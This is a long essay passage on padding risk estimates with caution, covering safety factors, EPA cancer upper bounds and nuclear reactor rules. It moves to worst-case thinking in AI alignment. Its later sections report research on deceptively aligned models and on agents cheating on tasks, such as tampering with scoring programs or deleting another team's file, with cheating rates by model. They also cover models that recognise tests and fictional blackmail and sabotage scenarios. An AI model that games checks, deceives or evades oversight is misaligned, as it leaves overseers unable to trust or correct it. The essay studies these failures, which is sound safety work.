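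The index has weaknesses too. The figure of 3 in 100,000 is right only if the normal curve still holds four standard deviations from the average, where engineers seldom have data. The figure also leaves out mistakes such as a fitter using the wrong bolts. A fixed factor gives some protection against mistakes nobody modelled, which is one good reason to keep it.

Aircraft designers also add caution beyond the safety factor of 1.5. They start from the highest expected load instead of the average. For a part whose failure alone would bring down the structure, they assume a strength that at least 99 percent of pieces should exceed. The margin over average conditions is therefore well above 1.5, and it can't be calculated from the factor alone.

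Even so, the engineers record the load estimate and the factor separately. If new measurements show that the expected load is 80, they can correct the estimate without revisiting how much margin to add. If a collapse would kill more people than they had thought, they can raise the factor without changing the load estimate. The Dutch planners' 66 centimetres above average high water had the same advantage.

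### How caution gets into a cancer estimate

Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how American health regulators in the 1980s put their caution into the estimate. Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely told the agency's leaders the most likely risk from a chemical, or the range of plausible risks. They usually reported only a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk almost certainly did not exceed. The agency's cancer specialists admitted that in most cases the plausible lower bound was zero.

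The scientists calculated the upper bound in three steps, starting with emissions. They often assumed that a factory ran at full capacity, though few did. They assumed that a new dye would stay in use for 40 years, when the average dye lasted less than a third as long. In the late 1970s the agency relied on emission figures about five times as high as its final ones when it gave high priority to benzene from one kind of chemical plant.

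Next the scientists estimated how much of the chemical people breathed or drank. For the benzene plants they used weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions that keep pollution near the ground are common. Industry critics repeated the calculation with local weather for each plant and concluded that the EPA's figures were more than 50 percent too high on average. To estimate the greatest risk to any one person, the scientists assumed that someone spent a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot.

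The last step, from exposure to cancer, was the most uncertain. Scientists usually had to give large doses to rats or mice and work out what a tiny dose would do to a person. The EPA generally drew a straight line from high doses down to low ones, so that a thousandth of the dose carried a thousandth of the risk. In most rival models the risk falls faster than the dose, and the straight line often gave figures hundreds or thousands of times as high as theirs. The scientists made several further choices in the same direction:

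- They replaced the best-fitting slope with the steepest one that the data did not rule out at the 95 percent confidence level, which usually doubled or tripled the estimate.
- They counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones.
- They used the results from the most sensitive strain of animal.
- They converted animal doses to human doses by surface area instead of weight. With mouse data, that raised the estimate about 13 times.

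Pessimistic assumptions compound, even though each may look prudent on its own. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and scientists set each at twice its expected value, their estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, times the expected risk.

Percentiles stack in a similar way. Suppose a risk is the product of emissions, exposure and potency, and a team sets each at its 95th percentile. Suppose also that the three are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal curve, and that each logarithm has the same standard deviation, σ. On the logarithmic scale, each 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above the middle, so together they lie 3 × 1.645σ above it. But independent quantities seldom all come out high at once, and the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ. The team's figure is therefore

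(3 × 1.645σ)/(√3 × σ) = 2.85

standard deviations above the middle, at about the 99.8th percentile. The true risk would exceed it about once in 450 cases, though the team may believe it has allowed for one case in 20. With five such quantities, the true risk would exceed the figure about once in 8,500 cases. To get the 95th percentile of a product of three, the team should set each quantity at about its 83rd.

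If an estimate multiplies three inputs, each set at a 95th percentile that is five times its median, the result is 125 times the median risk. The correct 95th percentile of the risk is only about 16 times the median, and the mean is about 4 times the median.

Nichols and Zeckhauser give a real example, the dry-cleaning fluid perchloroethylene. Analysts considered only two options for each of three choices: a straight-line model or a curved one, surface area or weight, and mice or rats. The highest resulting estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. No one could say which estimate was right, but standard practice was to report the highest.

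### How padding can reverse a ranking

Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly object that officials inflate some risks more than others. If officials inflated every risk tenfold, the public would worry too much but could still tell which risks were larger.

Suppose substance A would cause 20 cancers a year and substance B would cause 10. Cautious assessors double their estimate for A, to 40, and multiply their estimate for B by ten, to 100. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, though it is actually half as dangerous. If the two are competing pesticides and the government bans B, farmers will switch to A and the number of cancers will double.

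Uniform rules don't solve this problem. If scientists always use the most sensitive animal, a chemical tested in six strains will tend to get a higher risk estimate than an equally dangerous one tested in two, because there are more results to pick the highest from. The less anyone knows about a risk, the more room there is for cautious assumptions to raise the estimate. Car crashes leave little room, because officials can count the deaths. In the debate over air bags, people considered two estimates of lives saved very far apart if they differed by a factor of two, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100. New products also fare worse than old ones, because nobody yet knows how people will use them, and assessors may never examine the older products they would replace.

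Caution can even make a person choose the greater risk for herself. Imagine that she has to work with one of two chemicals. Chemical A gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that it carries a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. An upper-bound estimate makes B look ten times as dangerous as A. Her actual chance of getting cancer from B is

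0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000,

which is half her chance from A. Nichols and Zeckhauser call choosing A the "chemical A mistake". Being averse to risk does not justify it, because there are only two outcomes, cancer and no cancer, and B makes cancer less likely.

The case is less clear for a whole society. If 100,000 people use A, about 10 a year will get cancer. If they use B, there is a 5 percent chance of 100 cancers a year and otherwise none, for an average of 5. Some people think that 100 deaths from one cause are more than ten times as bad as 10 deaths. If badness rises with the square of the number, it is about 100 for A and 500 for B, so A becomes the better choice. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that a large accident is worse than the same number of separate deaths, but they say anyone who thinks so should give more weight to large losses and leave the probabilities alone, as the family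 did when it insured its house. The calculation with squares does this, since it keeps the chance that B is dangerous at 5 percent. They give the same advice for people who dread cancer more than other ways of dying.

Using the upper bound also penalizes the options that people could learn most about. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that if two drugs have the same expected risk, a regulator should prefer the more uncertain one, because it may prove safe, and doctors can stop using it if it proves unsafe. In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) illustrate this with a game of two rounds. One option succeeds half the time. The other has an unknown chance of success, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its chance in the first round is also one half. A player who tries the unknown option first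 should stay with it after a success, when its chance rises to two thirds, and switch after a failure. She can then expect about 1.08 successes over the two rounds, compared with 1 if she always picks the known option. This advantage depends on learning quickly. Doctors can find out within weeks that a drug causes rashes, but a chemical that causes cancer after 30 years may harm a generation before anyone knows.

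### Lead and benzene

In 1985 the EPA sharply tightened its limit on lead in petrol. It expected that 150,000 fewer children would have potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood, and that possibly 5,000 fewer middle-aged men would die each year from heart and circulatory disease. It estimated that the benefits would be at least three times the costs. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer.

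This was a reasonable worry, but the two sets of figures were not comparable. For benzene, scientists took the risk among workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, extended it in a straight line down to the few parts per billion in ordinary air, and applied it to the whole population. For lead, they counted only effects that studies had found at or near people's actual levels. The figure for deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. If the EPA had treated lead as it treated carcinogens, it would have extended the result to women, other ethnic groups and other ages, and the estimate would have been many times higher.

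The uneven caution could have reversed the ranking, but it didn't. Even the padded figure for benzene from service stations was fewer than four cancers a year. Further analysis suggested that total benzene emissions would fall, because leaded petrol was ruining the catalytic converters that remove benzene from exhaust.

As evidence of actual harm, Nichols and Zeckhauser cite a review by the economist John Morrall, who found that rules to prevent cancer tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules. Officials overestimating cancer risks could produce this difference, but so could voters fearing cancer more than accidents, so the review does not show how much of it the padding caused.

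### Why the mean and not the most likely value?

The mean is a better replacement for an upper bound than the most likely value is. For chemical B, the most likely value is zero, because B is probably harmless. It would still be zero if the chance that B is dangerous were 20 percent, although the risk from B would then be 1 in 5,000, twice the risk from A. A person comparing means would switch to A when the chance rose above 10 percent, which is when A becomes the safer choice.

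The mean has another advantage for an agency that deals with many chemicals. Suppose it has 100 substances like B, each used by a different 100,000 people. About five should turn out to be dangerous, and those five would cause about 500 cancers a year. The means also add up to 500, while the most likely values add up to zero and the upper bounds to 10,000. Neither of those last two totals is useful for deciding how much of a budget should go to cancer prevention.

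Nichols and Zeckhauser think that reporting the mean would also divide the work better. Scientists would estimate the risk, and officials, who answer to the public, would decide how much to spend on reducing it. If scientists raise their estimates to be cautious, officials who find out may start discounting them by guesswork, and each will guess differently.

But calculating a mean requires probabilities, and nobody could measure the probability that the straight-line model was right. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed asking several experts for their personal probabilities. They called this a long-term goal and suggested simpler changes in the meantime, such as using all the animal results instead of only the worst, and giving officials a range.

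### Finkel's defence of caution

By 1989 critics of conservative estimates were winning the argument, and the EPA had begun to lower some of its figures, usually by about a factor of ten. Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, thought the agency was moving too fast. He agreed that uneven caution distorts priorities. If assessors assume that somebody lives at the fence of every factory, their estimate will be nearly right for a factory with a house there and far too high for one surrounded by fields. But he thought the critics had treated every cautious assumption alike and overlooked errors that made estimates too low.

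Using the upper confidence limit from an animal study allows for something scientists do not know, whereas an assumption about where people live is easy to replace with facts. If 5 rats out of 50 develop tumours, the best estimate of each rat's chance is 10 percent. But if the true chance were 20 percent, about one experiment in 20 would still find tumours in five or fewer rats. More research could therefore raise the estimate as well as lower it.

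Finkel also listed risks that the standard method missed. Assessors commonly left out the chemicals that evaporate from hot water and that people inhale while they shower. They also assumed that everyone was equally susceptible to cancer, like inbred laboratory rodents. Suppose that 90 percent of people face a risk of 1 in 100,000 from a chemical and the other 10 percent are 20 times as sensitive. The average risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 in 100,000, nearly three times the risk to a typical person. Official figures were not necessarily too low overall, because some people are less sensitive than average and breeders often select laboratory animals that get cancer easily. But when some of a method's assumptions are too high and others are too low, its estimates may be closer to the truth than a list of only the high ones suggests.

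His best argument concerns the long upper tail of many risks. He accepted that when assessors multiply several cautious figures, the result is very unlikely to be too low, but he argued that the highest possible values may be large enough to matter even though they are improbable. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, yet only about 20 percent of the homes had more than that. An estimate of 10 would therefore not have exaggerated the average, even though it was higher than the level in four out of five homes.

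For a lognormal risk, the mean falls at a higher percentile as the uncertainty grows. If the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the mean is above the 95th percentile. An estimate that almost always proves too high can then still be lower than the mean, which Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted to use. The two sides are closer here than they seem, because the effect of uncertainty on the mean is also the reason for preferring it to the most likely value. Finkel's point does not justify the stacked figure in the earlier example, which was about 30 times the mean. Whether it justifies a particular official estimate depends on how uncertain the risk is and how many cautious steps went into the figure.

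Finkel gave an example of an estimate that was no longer cautious. The EPA had lowered its estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of 9. Government scientists then worked out the full range of uncertainty and found that the 95th percentile was 1.5 times the old estimate. The new estimate was therefore less than a thirteenth of the 95th percentile.

Finkel wanted assessors to report the whole range of possible risks, with the probability of each, instead of a single number. Officials could then choose openly how cautious to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed something similar, but wanted most decisions to rest on the mean. Finkel replied that a "best estimate" also contains a judgment about which errors matter most, and that anyone who uses one can still rank uncertain risks wrongly.

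In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, part of a 1994 National Research Council report, one committee member offered a milder defence, arguing that the EPA should keep cautious assumptions where the science is uncertain, but only if they are scientifically plausible. This test would rule out the assumption that someone never goes indoors. It would not by itself prevent cautious assumptions from stacking, because ten assumptions can each be plausible when their combination is not.

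### Comparing the estimates with evidence

The most direct test is to compare predictions from animals with the cancers people get. In 1989, according to Finkel, scientists could make this comparison for only about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride. One group found that the cautious methods agreed fairly well with the human data on average. Harvard researchers found that the straight-line model was not unduly conservative on average, because for many chemicals the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones.

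These results count against the idea that every step in the process wildly exaggerated the risk. But two dozen substances are a small sample, and probably not a typical one. Scientists could measure the harm from cigarettes, for example, because it was so large. A chemical that causes cancer in rats but not in people would not leave a clear record of human cases to compare. Even where estimates of a substance's potency agree, the assumptions about emissions and exposure may still have been unrealistic.

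In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) later examined 141 sites in Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They found that the EPA's cautious values gave risks 27 times as high as mean values did. With mean values, more than 40 percent of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where the agency could choose whether to act. This comparison does not resolve Finkel's objection that the central figures might themselves omit some of the risk.

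Another article, *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, describes a problem with thresholds. The EPA had already decided what level of risk was acceptable, but it then told assessors to estimate risks in a way that would lead to clean-ups far more protective than that level required. Someone who sets a strict limit expecting accurate estimates, and then receives padded ones, ends up being more cautious than they intended.

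Padding was only one reason for costly clean-up decisions. Another was that nobody required the clean-ups to pass a comparison of costs and benefits. Viscusi and colleagues report that at 99 Superfund sites the median cost of preventing one case of cancer was $10.9 billion, even with the EPA's upper-bound risks. That is about a thousand times what economists would usually consider worth paying. More accurate risk figures would have made the cost per case look even higher, but the padded ones were enough to show that most of these clean-ups would fail such a comparison.

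The same article lists agencies that still favoured upper bounds decades after the original complaint. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, an analysis of contaminated fish, done for the Food and Drug Administration, described its approach as having a bias toward safety. In 2016 a federal working group estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2050 at $69, using a discount rate of 3 percent. It also reported the 95th percentile, $212, but not the 5th. This is better than reporting only the $212, because readers can see the central estimate, but they still can't see how much lower the damage might be.

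### Nuclear safety moves towards best estimates

A large nuclear reactor depends on water to cool its core. If a major pipe breaks, an emergency system has to pump in more water before the fuel overheats. In January 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed American reactors, issued Appendix K, a list of cautious assumptions that companies had to use when calculating what would happen after such a break. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and the rule a year later. Under Appendix K, companies had to assume that the reactor had been running at 2% above its licensed power, an allowance for instrument error that the NRC (1999) later reconsidered. The calculation had to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

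In 1988 the NRC gave companies an alternative. A company could use a realistic model if it also estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability that the core would stay within the limits (Federal Register, 1988). The NRC considered the 95th percentile high enough. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that the commission would keep both the 2,200°F limit and the 17 percent limit on how much of the metal could oxidise.

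Suppose that a realistic calculation gives a peak temperature of 1,500°F, with a 95th percentile of 1,800°F, and that Appendix K gives 2,150°F. The reactor passes either way, because the limit is 2,200°F. But an operator who has only the Appendix K figure will think the margin is 50 degrees and may hold down the reactor's power, when even the 95th percentile leaves a margin of 400. These numbers are invented, but research after 1974 had shown a difference of this kind. The NRC said that temperatures in a real accident would be much lower than those that companies calculated under Appendix K.

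The NRC justified the change by saying that the old rule restricted some reactors needlessly and made electricity more expensive. It said the rule could also lead to worse emergency systems and procedures, because engineers were preparing for an accident unlike a real one. One critic objected that the NRC was acting only to save money and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC answered that safety factors exist because of uncertainty and should shrink when research reduces it. The reliability index follows the same logic, since a smaller spread allows a smaller margin for the same chance of failure. The NRC also said that companies could do more for safety by spending the money elsewhere, though it admitted that this benefit was hard to measure.

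The same Federal Register notice shows how padding can hide mistakes. One formula that Appendix K had listed as acceptable calculates how fast heat passes from the fuel to the cooling fluid. Later research showed that the formula overestimated cooling under some conditions, an error in the unsafe direction. The NRC removed the formula from the list but let companies keep it in already-approved models, because the other assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh the error. A company that changed its model in a way that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more could no longer rely on the formula under the conditions where it overestimated cooling.

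The NRC also stopped companies from letting errors cancel out. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40°F and another lowers it by 30°F, the net change is 10°F, but the company must add the sizes of the two. The total is 70°F, which is above the 50°F threshold, so the company must report the corrections within 30 days. Two large errors in opposite directions are still a sign that something may be wrong with the model.

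Companies were slow to switch. The commission let them keep using Appendix K, partly because a new analysis would be a burden for a plant that had nothing to gain from it. More than ten years later, most analyses still relied on the old assumptions, according to another NRC paper (1999). Those assumptions were still in the regulations in August 2026 (eCFR, *Appendix K to Part 50*). In 2000, the NRC relaxed the 2 percent allowance for power for plants that could show that their instruments were more accurate. A plant whose instruments had an error of 0.6 percent could apply to run at up to 1.4 percent more power.

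In 2026 the NRC went further, with draft guidance that would no longer require every plant's design to handle certain large pipe breaks. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) examined the most extreme case, in which a pipe snaps in two and water pours from both ends. It found no documented case in which the conditions it studied had caused such a break, but said that the long-term effects of ageing, combinations of different kinds of damage, and earthquakes at particular sites still needed attention. A record without such breaks is good evidence that they are rare, but weaker evidence about pipes older than any in the record.

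In July the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader revision, which its chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The 1988 change followed more than a decade of research on one kind of accident. The new proposal also drew on research and operating experience, but it carried out a presidential order and covered almost every stage of a plant's life. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates net savings of $1.86 billion for the agency and industry, before discounting.

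A company now needs the NRC's approval before it makes certain changes to its calculation methods. The proposed rule would let it make them without prior review if it had an acceptable programme for testing its models and measuring their uncertainty. A mistake in the company's own estimate of that uncertainty would then be more likely to go unnoticed, and there would be less padding elsewhere in the calculation to make up for it.

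## Why do some alignment researchers start from the worst case?

In 1988, the NRC could accept realistic models of a pipe break because engineers had studied that one kind of accident for more than a decade. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than today's. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including in untested situations. A misaligned system pursues something else, and the most worrying kind would be capable enough to hide it.

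### Six reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it could. It would take different evidence to refute each one.

One reason to start from the worst case is that an AI may be working against the people who oversee it. Suppose ten people check every action that a misaligned AI proposes. Even if very few possible actions are both harmful and hard for people to spot, the AI can search for one, as an attacker searches for the rare input that breaks a program. Because showing that such actions are rare doesn't defeat this argument, a critic has to show that nothing is searching for them, that they don't exist, or that they are too hard for the AI to find.

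Most of the possibilities may be bad even if no opponent is choosing among them. Someone who eats a random mushroom from a wood full of poisonous ones is in danger, although nobody is trying to poison him. His risk depends on what share of the mushrooms are poisonous. If half turn out to be edible, his chance of a safe meal is one half.

A solution to a hard case often covers easier ones. Some researchers develop training methods on the assumption that they will have no tools for looking inside a model. They expect to have some, but want an alternative that doesn't rely on them. They can therefore keep the assumption despite evidence that the tools will exist, but would lose their reason for it if someone proved that the problem can't be solved without the tools.

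Many small risks can add up. Shlegeris thinks it unlikely that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and corrupt it, but he suspects that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.999^100,

or about 9.5 percent. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total is only 0.1 percent, so better estimates of the individual risks could defeat this argument. So could evidence that a project would survive most of the failures on the list.

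Effort may also make the most difference in worlds that are worse than expected, unless those worlds are nearly hopeless. People tend to be too optimistic about their plans, although a team with a record of accurate forecasts would have little reason to correct for that.

A researcher who is removing small risks one at a time can agree with a critic that a scenario is far-fetched and still work on it, just as a cryptographer can assume an eavesdropper without expecting one. But a researcher who thinks that an AI will search for gaps, or that most outcomes are bad, has to disagree with the critic and defend a prediction.

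### How common are misaligned models?

The mistake that prompted Shlegeris to write his essay was confusing an AI that searches for gaps with the process that trains it.

Developers usually train a model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its score. A misaligned model produced this way might exploit any weakness in the developers' safeguards. But gradient descent does not search for misaligned models, so if only a few of the models it could produce are misaligned, it will probably produce one of the others.

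Suppose training has a 20 percent chance of producing a misaligned model, and such a model could get past the safeguards in ten ways. If the model can find any way that remains open, closing nine of the ten leaves the risk of a misaligned model getting past the safeguards at 20 percent. Changing the training so that it has only a 2 percent chance of producing a misaligned model cuts that risk to 2 percent, even with all ten ways open.

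Testing changes the calculation, because developers keep the models that pass. Suppose 60 out of every 100 training runs give an aligned model, 39 give a misaligned model that the tests catch, and one gives a misaligned model that passes. A company that retrains until a model passes has a 1 in 61 chance of keeping a misaligned one, or about 1.6 percent. If only one run in 100 gave an aligned model, and one still gave a misaligned model that passes, the chance would be one half. The company therefore needs to know the ratio of misaligned models that pass to aligned models.

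Evan Hubinger and colleagues made such a claim in 2019, when they wrote that there are more paths to "deceptive alignment" than to robust alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only as a means to some other goal. As Shlegeris points out, they were not saying that gradient descent tries to find such models. Evidence about which models training produces could prove their claim wrong.

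Gradient descent favours whatever scores well, so if the scoring has flaws, it may still favour a model that exploits them. A model's final training also doesn't fully determine what it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave before giving them the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents. Good behaviour on the examples is therefore weak evidence about a model's values, but developers have some influence over how common misaligned models are.

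### The Alignment Research Center's method

Some researchers decide which ideas to pursue by assuming the worst. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described his version in a 2021 essay, *My research methodology*. He proposes an algorithm for training an aligned AI, then looks for any plausible story in which the algorithm produces an AI that deliberately works against people. The story has to fit what researchers know about machine learning, but it doesn't have to be likely. If he finds one, he revises the algorithm or drops it, and starts again.

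Later that year Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied the method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera would show after any series of actions, and people judge from those predictions whether the diamond would be safe. But a thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted image would still look fine, even though the AI might have worked out that the diamond was gone.

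The report sets out the search for a solution as a game between a "builder", who proposes training methods, and a "breaker", who looks for ways they could fail. Two of the rounds go roughly like this:

- The builder proposes training a "reporter", an addition to the AI that answers questions about what it knows. People train it on cases where they are sure of the answers.
- The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the camera would believe. In every training case this gives the same answer as honest reporting. The two differ only when the camera fools people.
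- The builder adds a penalty for complicated reporters, hoping that honest reporting is simpler than imitating a person.
- The breaker replies that the AI might represent the world very differently from people. Translating its knowledge into human terms could then be more complicated than imitating a person.

Christiano and his colleagues considered several more proposals and left the problem open. Five years later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still gave it as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

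The breaker's first reply describes something that has happened on a small scale. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an AI rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earn the same reward as long as the coin stays there.

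The main advantage of ARC's method is speed, because a theorist can find the flaw in the simple reporter without training anything, long before anyone has built an AI capable enough to fail in that way. An algorithm that held up in every plausible story of how it might fail would also work however future networks turned out.

The method can also reject ideas that would probably work. Suppose the simple reporter would turn out honest in 90 percent of plausible cases, and a rival method in only 10 percent. ARC's test rejects both, because one plausible failure is enough to rule out a method. That makes sense in a search for a guarantee, but a company that had to choose between the two methods next month would need to know which was more likely to be honest. The test doesn't measure that because, like maximin, it ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

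A counterexample of this kind shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work. Someone who cites it as a prediction that the method will fail has turned a working assumption into a belief. The result also depends on which scenarios count as plausible. If the breaker could propose any scenario at all, every method would fail, just as every cipher would have failed Kerckhoffs's test if he had assumed that the enemy also knew the key.

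### Does computer security predict machine learning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people who work on advanced AI need a security mindset. In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 percent, objected that machine learning has little in common with computer security. He argued that most fields manage without a security mindset, including raising children, which he considered a better comparison for training a neural network.

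Pope mainly argued that a model in training doesn't face the kind of adversary that a computer system does. Users may try to trick a finished model into breaking its rules, but the model itself isn't trying to help them. He also thought that neural networks tolerate changes better than the systems that security experts and rocket engineers work on. Researchers can often swap one component of a network for another with little effect on what it does, while a similar swap could destroy a rocket.

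He also doubted that people who are good at finding flaws are the best guides to alignment. Everyone can see when an attack on a computer has worked, but there may be no way to check a description of how an AI might fail. The same objection applies to ARC's breaker, since a clever story can rule out a proposal even if nothing like it would ever happen.

One reader replied that rockets also have many modular parts, and that random changes damage networks too. Another asked what would happen if somebody deliberately rewarded an AI for bad behaviour. Pope's advice not to reward bad actions would not help against a developer who wanted them.

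Shlegeris's distinction leads to a more basic reply. Pope is right that gradient descent is not an enemy, which is a good reason to estimate how often it produces misaligned models instead of assuming that it will. But if it did produce a capable misaligned model, the developers would face an opponent, and the comparison with computer security would be much closer. Some developers therefore design certain safeguards as if the model were hostile, whether or not they believe it is.

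The lack of clear feedback is also a problem for optimists, because people who can't easily tell when a method has failed can't easily tell when it has worked either. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into how models work, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be 0 percent misaligned in Anthropic's tests but had become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. That result could mislead people even if the model wasn't hostile.

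Navaie (2026) goes further in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and says that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. That can be true, but the effect may be small. Suppose 80 of 100 models are aligned, 10 are openly misaligned and 10 are deceptive, and a test catches only the openly misaligned ones. Among the 90 that pass, the share of deceptive models rises from 10 to 11 percent. But the share of misaligned models of either kind falls from 20 to 11 percent, so a model that passes is still more likely to be aligned than it was before the test.

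People can also think well of today's models and still prepare for worse ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Evidence that current models are aligned can leave open whether future ones will be.

### How often models misbehaved in 2026

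In tests from 2026, some models cheated often when they had the chance and others did not. Too many cheated often for ordinary training to be reliably producing well-behaved models, but too few for training to almost always produce models that exploit gaps.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI safety company launched in December, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, and cheating might mean tampering with the program that scores its work. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, and the company runs each variant five times. Nine of the 20 models had these rates:

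| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
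| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. A planner who assumed that every agent cheats would miss these differences. Over 1,000 tasks like those in the test, she should expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat about eight times and Gemini 3.8 Flash more than 600 times. Even eight times may be too many if one of them could do serious damage.

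Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also chose the scenarios, so the rates may not apply to other work. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a different test, which measured whether outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. The rates in the table also don't measure how many models would scheme against their developers, because an agent can cheat on a task without having any lasting aim of its own.

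In July the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the rates at which five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026). The institute treated them as lower bounds because the program that checked for cheating could miss cases. It thought that cheating depended largely on how developers trained a model, and not only on how capable the model was. This supports Shlegeris's point that developers can lower the risk by changing what training produces. But the danger could grow even if the rate stayed constant. The institute warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

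### How far does alignment training generalize?

Pope's comparison with raising children implies that a model can learn good behaviour in some situations and apply it in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their test cases were fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

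They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they used examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1 percent.

Another set of examples did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas was 19 percent.

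Training on cases close to the test was less reliable, because it lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

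Both sides can find support in these results. The unexpected success of the advice examples fits Pope's view that networks can learn general lessons from ordinary training. Like the seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's dialogue, the narrow fix blocked the failures the developers had thought of and left others open. People worried about test results were also right that a near-zero rate could give false comfort.

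In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience. It reported that alignment training often generalized poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models had also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning might miss more. These findings are compatible with the results from May, which showed that some kinds of training generalize well, but a developer still has to find out whether a new kind does.

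Ordinary trial and error works best where researchers can measure the failure. Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. When researchers can try a promising method, it would be a mistake to reject it because of one plausible story about how it could fail. ARC's method is more useful where no trustworthy test exists, as with the AI that guards the diamond.

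### Why a good average can mislead

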